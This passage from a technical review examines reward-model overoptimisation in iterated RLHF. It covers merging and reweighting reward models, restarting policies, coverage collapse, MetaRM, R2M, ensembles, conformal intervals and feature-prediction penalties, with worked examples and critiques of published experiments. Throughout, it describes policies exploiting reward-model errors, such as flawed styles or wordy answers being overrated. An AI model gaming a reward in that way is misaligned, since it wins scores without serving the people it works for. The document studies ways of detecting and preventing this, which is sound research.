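An alternative that uses fewer resources is to keep the old reward models and discard their data. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways to combine all the reward models so far: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their parameters into a single model. None matched pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores gave no significant gain over using the latest model, and averaging the parameters helped only at moderate distances from the fine-tuned model.

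Averaging scores from different rounds' reward models can bring back an error that a later model had corrected. Suppose the round-one model scores an 800-word reply 8, the round-two model scores it −1.9, and both score a better, 250-word reply 2.5. The long reply averages about 3.1, so it still wins. Taking the lowest score avoids this error, but the result then depends on the arbitrary constant in each model's scores unless developers first put the scores on a common scale.

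With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by round four they performed almost as well as pooling. Merging may therefore work even better with reward models of realistic size. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and running several large reward models during policy training takes a lot of compute.

### Restarting the policy or continuing from the last one

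Starting each round from the previous round's policy saves computation, but it lets faults accumulate along with gains. In the example of the flawed style, training with β at 0.3 increased the style's share of responses from 0.1 percent to 96 percent. Suppose the next reward model correctly scores the style at −1. The style almost disappears if the policy restarts from the original model. But if the penalty keeps the policy close to the previous round's, the best policy for the new objective still uses the style in 44 percent of responses.

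In the experiment, restarting was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two and did not recover. Their mean gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted, with preference data sampled the same way, improved each time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's outputs had become too uniform for training to find better ones. The KL penalty was too weak to account for the failure.

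As a compromise, they also tried starting each round from parameters partway between the previous round's starting and final parameters. Results improved steadily from round to round, particularly with the larger reward model, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. The drawback of restarting is that the policy has to relearn in every round what it learned in the previous one.

A recent paper, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), seems to support the opposite advice. It proves that REINFORCE, the simple algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build, can make the best response exponentially rare even while the average reward rises. The paper calls this coverage collapse, using "coverage" to mean how readily a policy produces the best responses, not how well a dataset represents the policy's outputs. In the paper's example, the initial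 policy writes the best response at least one time in six, so best-of-n would find it after a few draws. REINFORCE can still need exponentially many steps to learn it, even with exact updates and a KL penalty towards the initial policy.

The problem arises because rare responses have little effect on each update. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, a good one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.4, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.4. The mean reward is 0.56. The update pushes each response up or down by its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the mean. The push is 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088 for the best response and 0.4 × 0.34 = 0.136 for the good one. The good response therefore becomes even more likely relative to the best one, because it was more common to begin with. The theorem's construction uses an extreme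 version of this imbalance.

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to use a strong KL penalty and regularly reset its reference to the latest policy. Each stage then makes a small, manageable improvement, and the improvements add up. If every stage reaches its optimum, the policy after T stages is

> π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(T × r(y)/β)

which is the policy that a single stage would produce with a penalty of β/T. This is a "reference reset", but it moves the anchor forward to the latest policy, while a restart in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues takes the policy back to the fine-tuned model.

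The theory assumes that the reward is correct. When it is wrong, resets compound the error. With β at 1, one stage raises the flawed style's share from 0.1 to 2 percent. If the reward model keeps overrating the style, the share reaches 29 percent after a second stage and 89 percent after a third, even though the penalty in each stage looks strong. Fresh labels between rounds may correct such an error.

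The policies that continued from the previous round did poorly, but they had neither a correct reward nor a strong penalty, so this does not contradict the theory. Together, the two results suggest that moving the reference forward is safe only while the reward model remains accurate.

### Less varied outputs make less useful pairs

New comparisons can become much less informative when the policy's replies lose variety, the problem that led Bai and colleagues to sample from several snapshots at once. In the example of replies whose quality depends on length, the information a pair provides about the slope grows with the square of the difference in length, as long as the difference is small. If the policy's replies vary half as much in length, labellers must compare about four times as many pairs to estimate the slope equally well.

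Response pairs can also rarely expose an error once nearly all of the policy's responses contain it. When 96 percent of responses had the flawed style, about 8 percent of pairs could still expose it. At 99.9 percent, only 0.2 percent of pairs could, which is no more than in the original data.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rounds can cause this concentration even when the preferences are known exactly. It analyses methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. If preferences follow a consistent ranking and the reference is always the latest policy, the policy eventually gives almost all its probability to the top response. This is harmless if the ranking is right and nobody wants variety, but new comparisons would reveal almost nothing. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the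 policy can still become very concentrated if the penalty is weak.

If preferences are circular, the policy may never settle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. If the reference policy is fixed and uniform, and comparisons are drawn only from the latest policy, the policy keeps oscillating when β is below about 0.17. If half of the sampled responses come from a fixed uniform policy, the threshold drops to about 0.09. If the reference is always the latest policy, the policy oscillates at any β.

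Chen and colleagues saw both effects in simulations based on human ratings of four responses per prompt. They did not train any language models, and they compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, a method that can itself create circular preferences. The simulations confirm the mathematics but are weak evidence of how often such cycles occur in practice.

Prompts can also become less useful over several rounds. In reasoning tasks with right and wrong answers, a useful pair needs one of each. If the policy answers a problem correctly half the time, two attempts produce such a pair 50 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent at 95 percent accuracy and 2 percent at 1 percent accuracy. As the policy improves, fewer problems are moderately difficult, which *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) gives as a probable reason why repeated rounds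 of DPO stop helping. When the researchers divided a mathematics dataset into five parts and used a new part in each round, performance kept improving. Wolf and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses the same prompts in every round, so their plateau may have a similar cause.

More varied comparisons also seem to delay overoptimisation. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes policies trained against written rubrics on health and finance questions. Performance peaked early and then fell quickly with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics revised using a single pair of responses. The decline came much later when the rubrics were revised repeatedly using diverse, high-quality pairs. Those rubrics also drew on more pairs, so variety may not explain the whole delay.

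### When a correction leads to another error

A reward model may be too simple to keep every correction. Suppose it scores length with a single slope and trains only on the latest batch. It learns from a batch of short replies that longer is better, so the policy writes long replies. It then learns from those that shorter is better, and the next policy writes replies that are too short. Pooling data from all rounds stops the swings but produces a compromise slope that is wrong for both short and long replies.

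*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reports a related failure in a simulation. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away. Such failures were most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and using a larger one often helped substantially.

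Their derivation shows that when the labels are accurate, a training step on an overrated output lowers its score. They also argue that the policy's exploitative outputs reinforce the errors it exploits. With accurate labels, this could only happen through side effects, such as changes to the scores of other outputs or the loss of older samples.

The proposed remedy adjusts each response's score according to how retraining is likely to change it. In its simplest practical form, it compares the scores from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the method lowers it further, on the assumption that it is still too high.

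Gauthier and colleagues tested a version of this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, with another model of the same size acting as the labeller. Their version won 242 of 817 comparisons with standard iterated RLHF, lost 201 and tied 374. Another version, which consulted the labeller when choosing responses, won 63 percent of the comparisons that were not ties, but it had information that the standard method lacked. The comparisons also used only the final models, so they don't show whether the standard policy had deteriorated over its 500 rounds.

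Developers can also introduce a new error when they correct an old one. In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, answers became shorter but more confident, and the strongest penalty cut accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56 to 41 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked.

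The experiment had only one round of training, so we can only infer that such substitutions carry over from round to round. The inference is plausible because developers usually look for biases they already know about. If the next round's labels or penalties target confidence, training may raise the score through some other feature.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed dataset cannot rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with identical results on such a dataset, can raise true reward for one reference policy and lower it for another. This holds even if developers know the true reward of every response in the dataset. In one of their tests, a published correction for length bias cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But among responses to the same prompt, which policy training compares, four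 of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

A recommended test is to optimise against the corrected reward model, using best-of-n or a short training run, before relying on it. Developers should then measure the outputs' correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user, and repeat the test with a second reference policy. The test can detect one feature replacing another only among the features developers measure.

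## Can the reward model be adapted to new outputs without new labels?

Several methods update the reward model during policy training without collecting new human comparisons. They use the policy's own outputs, which training already produces and which are examples of the text the reward model now has to score. But unlabelled outputs don't show which of two responses people would prefer, so that information has to come from the old comparisons or from an existing model's judgements.

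### Reweighting the old comparisons

To adapt a misspecified reward model to the new policy's outputs, Ackermann and colleagues refit it to the same labelled pairs, with more weight on the pairs that the new policy is more likely to write. The average loss on the new policy's pairs can be rewritten as an average over the old ones:

> L_new = sum over pairs of P_new(pair) × loss
>
> = sum over pairs of P_old(pair) × (P_new(pair) / P_old(pair)) × loss
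>
> = E_old[w × loss]

The prompts are the same for both policies, and people's choice between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. These probabilities cancel, so the weight w for responses A and B is the product of their density ratios:

> w = (π_new(A) / π_old(A)) × (π_new(B) / π_old(B))

Minimising the weighted loss gives the best parameters for the new policy's outputs if data is unlimited, but with finite data, a few pairs with enormous weights can make the fit very noisy. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. In the flawed-style example with β = 0.3, a pair of flawed responses has a weight of about 915,000.

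A standard measure of how much data is left after weighting is the number of pairs divided by the average squared weight, which here is (1 + χ²)². This average is about 840,000 in the example, so 278,496 pairs, the number in the study's language-model experiments, would be equivalent to about a third of one pair.

The practical version therefore uses much flatter weights, and it works in stages:

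1. Label pairs of responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, and fit a reward model to them with equal weights.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 samples with PPO, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.
3. Calculate how likely the new policy is to write each old response, and refit the reward model to the same labelled pairs with the new weights.
4. Train the policy on another 100,000 samples against the refitted reward model. Measure the KL penalty from the policy at the end of step 2, since the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy. Also reset PPO's optimiser and its value network, which predicts the expected reward.
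5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each further stage.

An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference responses.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
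| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The method beat ordinary training in every row, though only the first row averages several seeds (three, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points). It also raised the win rate from 57.0 to 70.4 percent when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge. In a longer run, the win rate levelled off, at 74.4 percent after four stages and 74.9 after five.

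### Do the weights cause the improvement?

The weights in these experiments are so flat that they can hardly explain gains of this size. The formula is

> weight = (P_new / (0.9 × P_old + 0.1 × P_new))^0.001

where P_new and P_old are the pair's probabilities under the two policies. With the exponent alone, a pair whose log ratio is 100 nats would have a weight of only about 1.1. The mixture in the denominator also keeps the fraction below 10, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Weights can fall somewhat further below 1, to about 0.9 for a log ratio of −100.

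In the flawed-style example, a pair with one flawed and one ordinary response would count 22,000 times as much as a pair of ordinary responses under exact weights, but 0.8 percent more under the flattened weights.

Ackermann and colleagues say the exponent roughly takes a geometric mean of the per-token density ratios, since their chat responses have 106 tokens each. But a geometric mean over the 212 tokens in a pair would need an exponent of about 0.005, nearly five times the one they used. Refitting worked well in their illustration with points in a square, but that illustration used exact weights, so it is weak evidence that refitting works with flattened ones.

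They also tested parts of the method separately, with one run each on summaries:

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO, resetting the value network and optimiser | 60.0 |
| PPO, moving the KL reference to the latest policy | 67.5 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the full method. That reward model evidently remained useful when the policy moved further from the fine-tuned model than the original penalty had allowed. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

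The other 4.2 points may not come from the weights either, because the full method also replaces the reward model with a newly trained one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data with different seeds make partly different mistakes. A policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes may therefore lose some of its false reward under the second, even if every pair has equal weight. Refitting the reward model with equal weights would separate the two effects, but Ackermann and colleagues do not report that experiment.

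In tests of different weight strengths without the mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent, against 64.4 percent for PPO. A log ratio of 100 nats gives a weight of 1.1 at an exponent of 0.001 and 20 at 0.03, yet the win rates show no trend. Each result comes from a single run, and chance differences between runs may be large, since two runs of the two-stage method with the default weights reached 68.6 and 74.4 percent. The staged procedure clearly works, but there is little evidence that it does so by correcting for distribution shift.

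### Spreading the scores apart

During policy training, a reward model's scores for different responses move closer together, and MetaRM tries to restore the differences between them. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025), Dou, Liu and colleagues sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference between their scores. The variance of this difference fell as PPO went on, and by the end most differences were close to zero.

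The paper concludes that the reward model had lost its ability to tell responses apart. But some of the shrinkage in reward differences was probably correct, because PPO also made the responses more similar. The paper's similarity index rose from 0.07 to 0.47 for harmlessness prompts and from 0.06 to 0.36 for summaries.

MetaRM retrains the reward model before each round of policy training. Every update has four steps:

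1. Take several unlabelled responses per prompt from the latest policy, and measure how far apart their scores are. The measure, J, adds up the logistic function of the absolute difference between each two scores.
2. Temporarily move the reward model's parameters θ in the direction that increases J, to θ′ = θ + η × ∇J(θ).
3. Calculate the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss L on old labelled pairs, using the temporary parameters θ′.
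4. Go back to θ and apply the gradient from step 3, so that the new parameters are θ − α × ∇L(θ′).

The constants η and α set the sizes of the two moves. The aim is a reward model that still fits the old labels when its scores for new responses spread apart.

The spread cannot show which response is better, because an absolute difference stays the same if two responses swap scores. In the example where long replies ramble, the reward model with two slopes wrongly gives 1 point per 100 words beyond 300. Changing this slope to either 1.5 or −1.5 would spread the scores of long replies further apart. Step 2 raises the slope from 1, which is the wrong direction. Step 4 then leaves the slope at 1, because the old pairs don't constrain it.

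The update isn't guaranteed to widen the gaps, either. Suppose a reward model has only one parameter, a slope, and the old labels fit best when it is 1. If step 2 temporarily adds 0.2, step 3 measures the loss after that addition, so training settles at a slope of 0.8 and the gaps end up narrower than with ordinary training. Real networks have many parameters and may behave differently, and Dou and colleagues did find wider gaps after MetaRM, on differences rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

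The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. People compared the trained policy's responses with those of the supervised fine-tuned model on 100 prompts per task. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which they preferred the trained policy, with ties counted separately.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 54 |
| 2 | 63 | 65 | 57 |
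| 3 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | 77 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 69 |

The early gains are much larger than the sampling error of about 5 points for each figure. The final declines are less certain, but evaluation by GPT-4 showed declines of 5 to 6 points in the same rounds. In the fourth round on the dialogue data, the reward kept rising while perplexity, a measure of how unlikely text is under a language model, fluctuated. Dou and colleagues say the reward may not be reliable in later rounds, and they still need GPT-4 or human evaluation to decide when to stop.

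The best round also beat ordinary PPO on every task. On harmlessness, people preferred it on 58 prompts and PPO on 18. But MetaRM's policies had three or four rounds of training, and the study didn't run the old reward model for the same number of rounds. It also didn't measure the reward model's accuracy on the new policy's outputs. On held-out pairs from the old data, the reward model trained with MetaRM was about as accurate as one trained the ordinary way.

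### Letting the models label their own outputs

A more direct approach is to create synthetic labels for the policy's outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first train a policy with ordinary RLHF, then sample ten outputs from it for each instruction. Another language model groups outputs that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half the outputs, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response, and a random output from another group becomes the rejected one. The researchers add these synthetic pairs to the human ones, retrain the reward model, and then train the policy again from the fine-tuned model.

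The new information comes from assuming that the most common answer is the best one. This assumption is reasonable when a question has one correct answer and the policy's mistakes vary. It fails when policy training has made one mistake common. If 96 percent of a policy's responses contain the same false claim, the synthetic labels will nearly always favour that claim. The old reward model's preferences also carry over, because its scores determine which response from the largest group is used. In the study, preferred responses averaged 510 characters and rejected ones 449, so the synthetic pairs could teach or reinforce a preference for longer responses.

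The synthetic labels agreed with simulated annotators on 59 percent of pairs. Labels from the old reward model on two random outputs agreed 56 percent of the time, and labels from the policy itself agreed 52 percent of the time. Even if the annotators were always right and the errors in the synthetic labels were random, each synthetic label on a close comparison would provide only about 3 percent as much information as a correct one.

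The improvements were accordingly modest. When people judged responses to 805 instructions, the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 57.4 percent, compared with 55.1 percent for PPO, a difference that could be due to chance. With simulated judges, the gains were 3 to 5 points on three benchmarks. Ackermann and colleagues later wrote their own version of the method for comparison, and it did worse than PPO in three of four tests.

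Lang and colleagues also tried a variant without synthetic labels. It treats two outputs for the same instruction as two views of the same thing, and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share. The simulated win rate rose from 46.8 to 49.1 percent. Keeping what the outputs share is an odd goal for a reward model, which has to detect how two outputs for the same instruction differ.

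### Reading the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the policy computes for each token. Hidden states change as the policy trains, even for the same text, so they may help the reward model follow the shift in the policy's outputs.

An ordinary reward model condenses the prompt and response into one list of numbers, which its last layer turns into a score. R2M adds an attention module that uses this summary to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states, producing a second summary. The score then depends on a mixture:

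> combined summary = ω × reward model's summary + (1 − ω) × summary from the policy's hidden states

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model as if people had preferred the higher-scoring one. A second loss, the entropy term, pushes the scores within each group apart. R2M updates only the attention module and the last layer, so it adds little computation.

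Neither loss uses information about human preferences beyond what the reward model already had. In the earlier example, where a response full of buzzwords scored 20 and a concise, useful one scored 8, R2M would label the buzzword-filled response as preferred. The entropy term also standardises the scores first, so, like GRPO, it can magnify trivial gaps.

R2M nevertheless improved every policy in the study. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The win rates are length-adjusted and come from AlpacaEval 2.0.

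| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4 |
| Last layer retrained on its own rankings, no hidden states | 31.0 |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4 |
| R2M without retraining | 24.4 |
| R2M with only the entropy term | 31.5 |
| R2M with only the preference loss | 32.3 |
| Full R2M | 34.5 |

On summaries, R2M raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 75.3 to 81.6 percent. Retraining only the last layer on the reward model's own rankings lowered the win rate to 66.9 percent, so that kind of self-training can make results worse.

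The result with noise shows that the hidden states contained something useful, but not that they helped by tracking changes in the policy. They also give the reward model a second language model's representation of the response, which could make its scores more accurate even if the policy never changed. Using hidden states from a frozen copy of the initial policy would separate the two explanations, but the study did not test this.

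Part of the gain may also have come from larger score gaps. In RLOO, making every gap larger has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, and R2M's policies did move further from the reference policy. The entropy term alone, which uses no labels of any kind, produced about half the improvement over the frozen reward model.

Huang and colleagues report that R2M raised the reward model's accuracy from 72.3 percent to 77.4 percent with one policy and 78.6 percent with the other. These figures come from 1,024 pairs in the UltraFeedback test set, not from the trained policies' outputs, so they don't measure performance under the shift. The paper's theoretical bound on the reward model's error has one term that hidden states can reduce and another that grows with the distribution shift and is the same with and without R2M.

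### What the old comparisons can supply

Reweighting is the only one of these methods that takes all its information about preferences from people. It can work if the old data include some comparisons between replies like the new outputs, but these have had little effect on the reward model. Suppose one in every 1,000 old pairs compares two replies longer than 300 words, the rest compare shorter replies, and the new policy writes only long ones. A reward model with a single slope for length, fitted to 10,000 such pairs, learns that longer is better because short replies dominate the data. With exact weights, only the ten long pairs count, and the slope becomes about −1, which favours shorter replies.

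The refitted reward model is then inaccurate on short replies, which is a good reason to update the KL reference along with the reward model, as Ackermann and colleagues do.

Reweighting would not improve a reward model with two slopes, because the ten long pairs already determine its second slope. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' result that ordinary fitting is hard to improve on when the model can represent the true reward. Reweighting is therefore most likely to help when the reward model is too simple and the old data still contain enough relevant pairs.

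Unlimited old data would always cover the new outputs completely, but the number of pairs needed soon becomes too large to collect. For a policy 10 nats from the old one, the average squared weight is at least e^20, or about 485 million, so by the measure described earlier, even a million old pairs would be worth less than one new pair.

Reweighting the 10,000 old pairs doesn't help if none of them contains a reply longer than 300 words. The largest weights go to the longest replies available, which are nearly 250 words. Longer replies are still better at that length, so the refitted slope stays at 1. In the earlier example, eight new comparisons between long replies were enough to reverse the slope.

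## Can training keep away from outputs the reward model cannot judge?

Training can try to avoid kinds of output that the reward model cannot judge, even when nobody has labelled any examples of them. This requires a sign that a score is unreliable and a rule for what to do about it.

| Method | Sign of an unreliable score | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The response is much likelier than under the reference policy | Subtracts reward |
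| Ensemble | Several reward models disagree | Takes the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty |
| Conformal intervals | The predicted range of ratings is wide | Gives the response less weight |
| Feature prediction | A small network fails to predict the reward model's internal features | Subtracts a penalty |
| Prompt restriction | The prompt is unlike the reward model's training prompts | Leaves the prompt out |
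| Routing | The pair is far from the training data | Asks a better judge |

Most of these methods rely on an assumption that Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, writes down explicitly:

> average size of the reward error ≤ f(uncertainty)

Here f is an increasing function. If f is close to zero when uncertainty is low, then low-uncertainty scores are accurate. Singha tested a method based on this assumption in grid worlds and on simulated robots, so those results don't show whether the assumption holds for reward models that score text.

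### The KL penalty

The KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, regardless of whether the reward model's score is correct. In the flawed-style example, it would penalise an equally rare style just as much if that style's true value were 3.

The penalty may not even keep outputs close to the reward model's training data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the labelled responses often come from a model other than the reference policy, in which case the reward model may already be unreliable on the reference policy's text.

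In 2022, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, much as stopping the run early would. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

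A penalty that acts like early stopping can still be useful, because a developer without gold scores doesn't know when to stop. But when Coste and colleagues trained policies against single reward models fitted to noisy labels, they needed β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and a penalty this strong significantly reduced the gold reward.

More recently, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters (*Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025). When training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model collapsed early, they found that adding a KL penalty helped keep it stable. They give no figures that isolate the penalty's effect, since every run they list for that reward model used β = 0.001.

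With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the penalty was unnecessary. A run without it scored 91.0 on the ArenaHard benchmark, compared with 90.0 for a run with the penalty and two other stabilising measures. This fits the early-stopping account, in which the penalty limits the damage from a poor reward model but does not make its scores more accurate.

### Ensembles

An ensemble treats disagreement as the warning sign. Several reward models learn from the same comparisons, and Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining their scores r_1 to r_k:

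> mean = (r_1 + … + r_k) / k
>
> worst case = min(r_1, …, r_k)
>
> variance-penalised = mean − λ × variance

The constant λ sets how much reward the policy loses when the models disagree. Suppose λ is 0.5 and three reward models score the 800-word reply from the running example, which has a true value of −2. The models may have learned different slopes for long replies, or nearly the same wrong slope.

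| Reply | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 800 words, different slopes | 8, 3, −2 | 3 | −2 | −5.3 |
| 800 words, same wrong slope | 7.5, 8, 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |

When the models disagree, the mean still scores the long reply higher, but the two cautious rules score it lower. Every rule scores the long reply higher, by at least 5 points, if the models share the error.

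Comparisons leave a constant in the scores undetermined, so the cautious rules also need scores on a common scale. Eisenstein and colleagues set the constant by adding a loss term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

In the main experiments by Coste and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and each ensemble had five reward models with 44 million parameters. The five started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three rules ended with about 30 percent more gold reward than the average single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, the gain reached up to 75 percent. Overoptimisation did not occur with the cautious rules in either case, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy.

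With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated the rest without notably reducing reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, disagreement among the models rose by only about 20 percent during training, far less than when the policy trained on the mean. The variance penalty therefore kept the policy where the models agreed.

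The setup may overstate how well ensembles work, though. Random label flips encourage different errors in different models, which can show up when the models are compared, whereas human labels can lead every model to learn the same shortcut.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found smaller gains from ensembles. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the fine-tuned policy 85.3 percent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3 percent. Using five with different pre-training seeds raised it to 90 percent, but this requires five separate pre-training runs. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives.

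During reinforcement learning, the score from the larger reward model sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pre-training.

Even in those ensembles, every model rewarded some errors, including the lists described earlier. When the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the source text. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

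Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The assumption in Singha's formula then fails, because the members disagree little even though their error is large.

### Conformal intervals

Pan and colleagues train a single reward model to predict a range of ratings for each response. Their method works like this:

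1. Train the reward model on numerical ratings. For each response it outputs a series of quantiles, such as the value below which it expects a tenth of ratings to fall. The middle quantile serves as the score.
2. Take held-out responses with known ratings, and find how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles an interval must span to contain the true rating 90 percent of the time.
3. For each new response, build the narrowest interval that spans that many gaps. Its width is the measure of uncertainty.
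4. Convert the width into a noise variance, and use it to shrink the response's advantage in GRPO.

The new advantage is

> advantage = S / (S + response's noise variance) × (score − group's mean) / √S

where S, the signal variance, is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance.

In the earlier example of a request for a brief tip, a wordy response scored 20 and a concise, useful one scored 8. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the wordy response and 1 for the other three. The method then reduces the wordy response's advantage from 1.66 to 0.40. But the concise response's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, so training still makes that response less likely. Its advantage stays negative because the method leaves the group's mean unweighted, and the wordy response's unreliable score still inflates that mean.

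Step 2 is a form of conformal prediction, which comes with a coverage guarantee. If a new response comes from the same source as the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all the responses by the interval width each needs. An interval rule that covers 90 percent of the held-out ratings should therefore cover the new one with about 90 percent probability. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new responses would not change their joint probability.

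Policy training breaks this condition. Suppose the intervals contain the true value for every ordinary response but for no response in the flawed style. Coverage is 99.9 percent under the reference policy, but it falls to about 4 percent after training with β = 0.3 because 96 percent of responses then have the flawed style.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy training may make the intervals unreliable. They propose recalibrating as training proceeds, which would require new ratings of the policy's outputs. Weighted conformal prediction, an existing variant, instead weights the held-out examples by their density ratios, but this has the same problem as reweighting old comparisons. In the flawed-style example, 1,000 held-out responses would give an effective sample size of about one.

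The reward model also predicts the interval's width, and on unfamiliar text that prediction can be as wrong as the score. The training loss does not force the interval to widen on such text.

The experiments measure how well the method predicts ratings on existing datasets. On UltraFeedback, the score explained 79.4 percent of the variation in ratings among the half of test responses with the narrowest intervals. The figure was 77.0 percent for the best of the other uncertainty methods and 56.3 percent for a randomly chosen half. Interval width therefore identifies unreliable scores on familiar kinds of text. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests in online RLHF to later work.

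### Predicting the reward model's features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity more directly. They freeze the reward model and train a small network to predict its internal features on typical responses from the policy. The network should predict familiar text well and unusual text badly, so its error becomes a penalty:

> adjusted score = score − λ × squared prediction error

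In other areas of reinforcement learning, a similar error serves as a bonus that encourages exploration. Yu and colleagues reverse its sign.

The test of the method used best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The small network learned from responses to school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

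| Selection rule | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, best n | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Score alone, n = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Adjusted score, n = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Prediction error alone, n = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. A network trained to predict random features instead of the reward model's features did much worse. In a separate comparison, with the same strong penalty for both, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0 percent with the reward model's features and 74.9 percent with random ones. Larger networks had about half the prediction error but gave slightly lower accuracy, perhaps because they also predicted unusual text well.

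On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model's score altogether worked best. The rule then picks the most typical response, which is sensible when the policy's typical answers are better than those the reward model scores highest. Format may also explain part of the gain. In one example, the response the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wordy, wrong and missing the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

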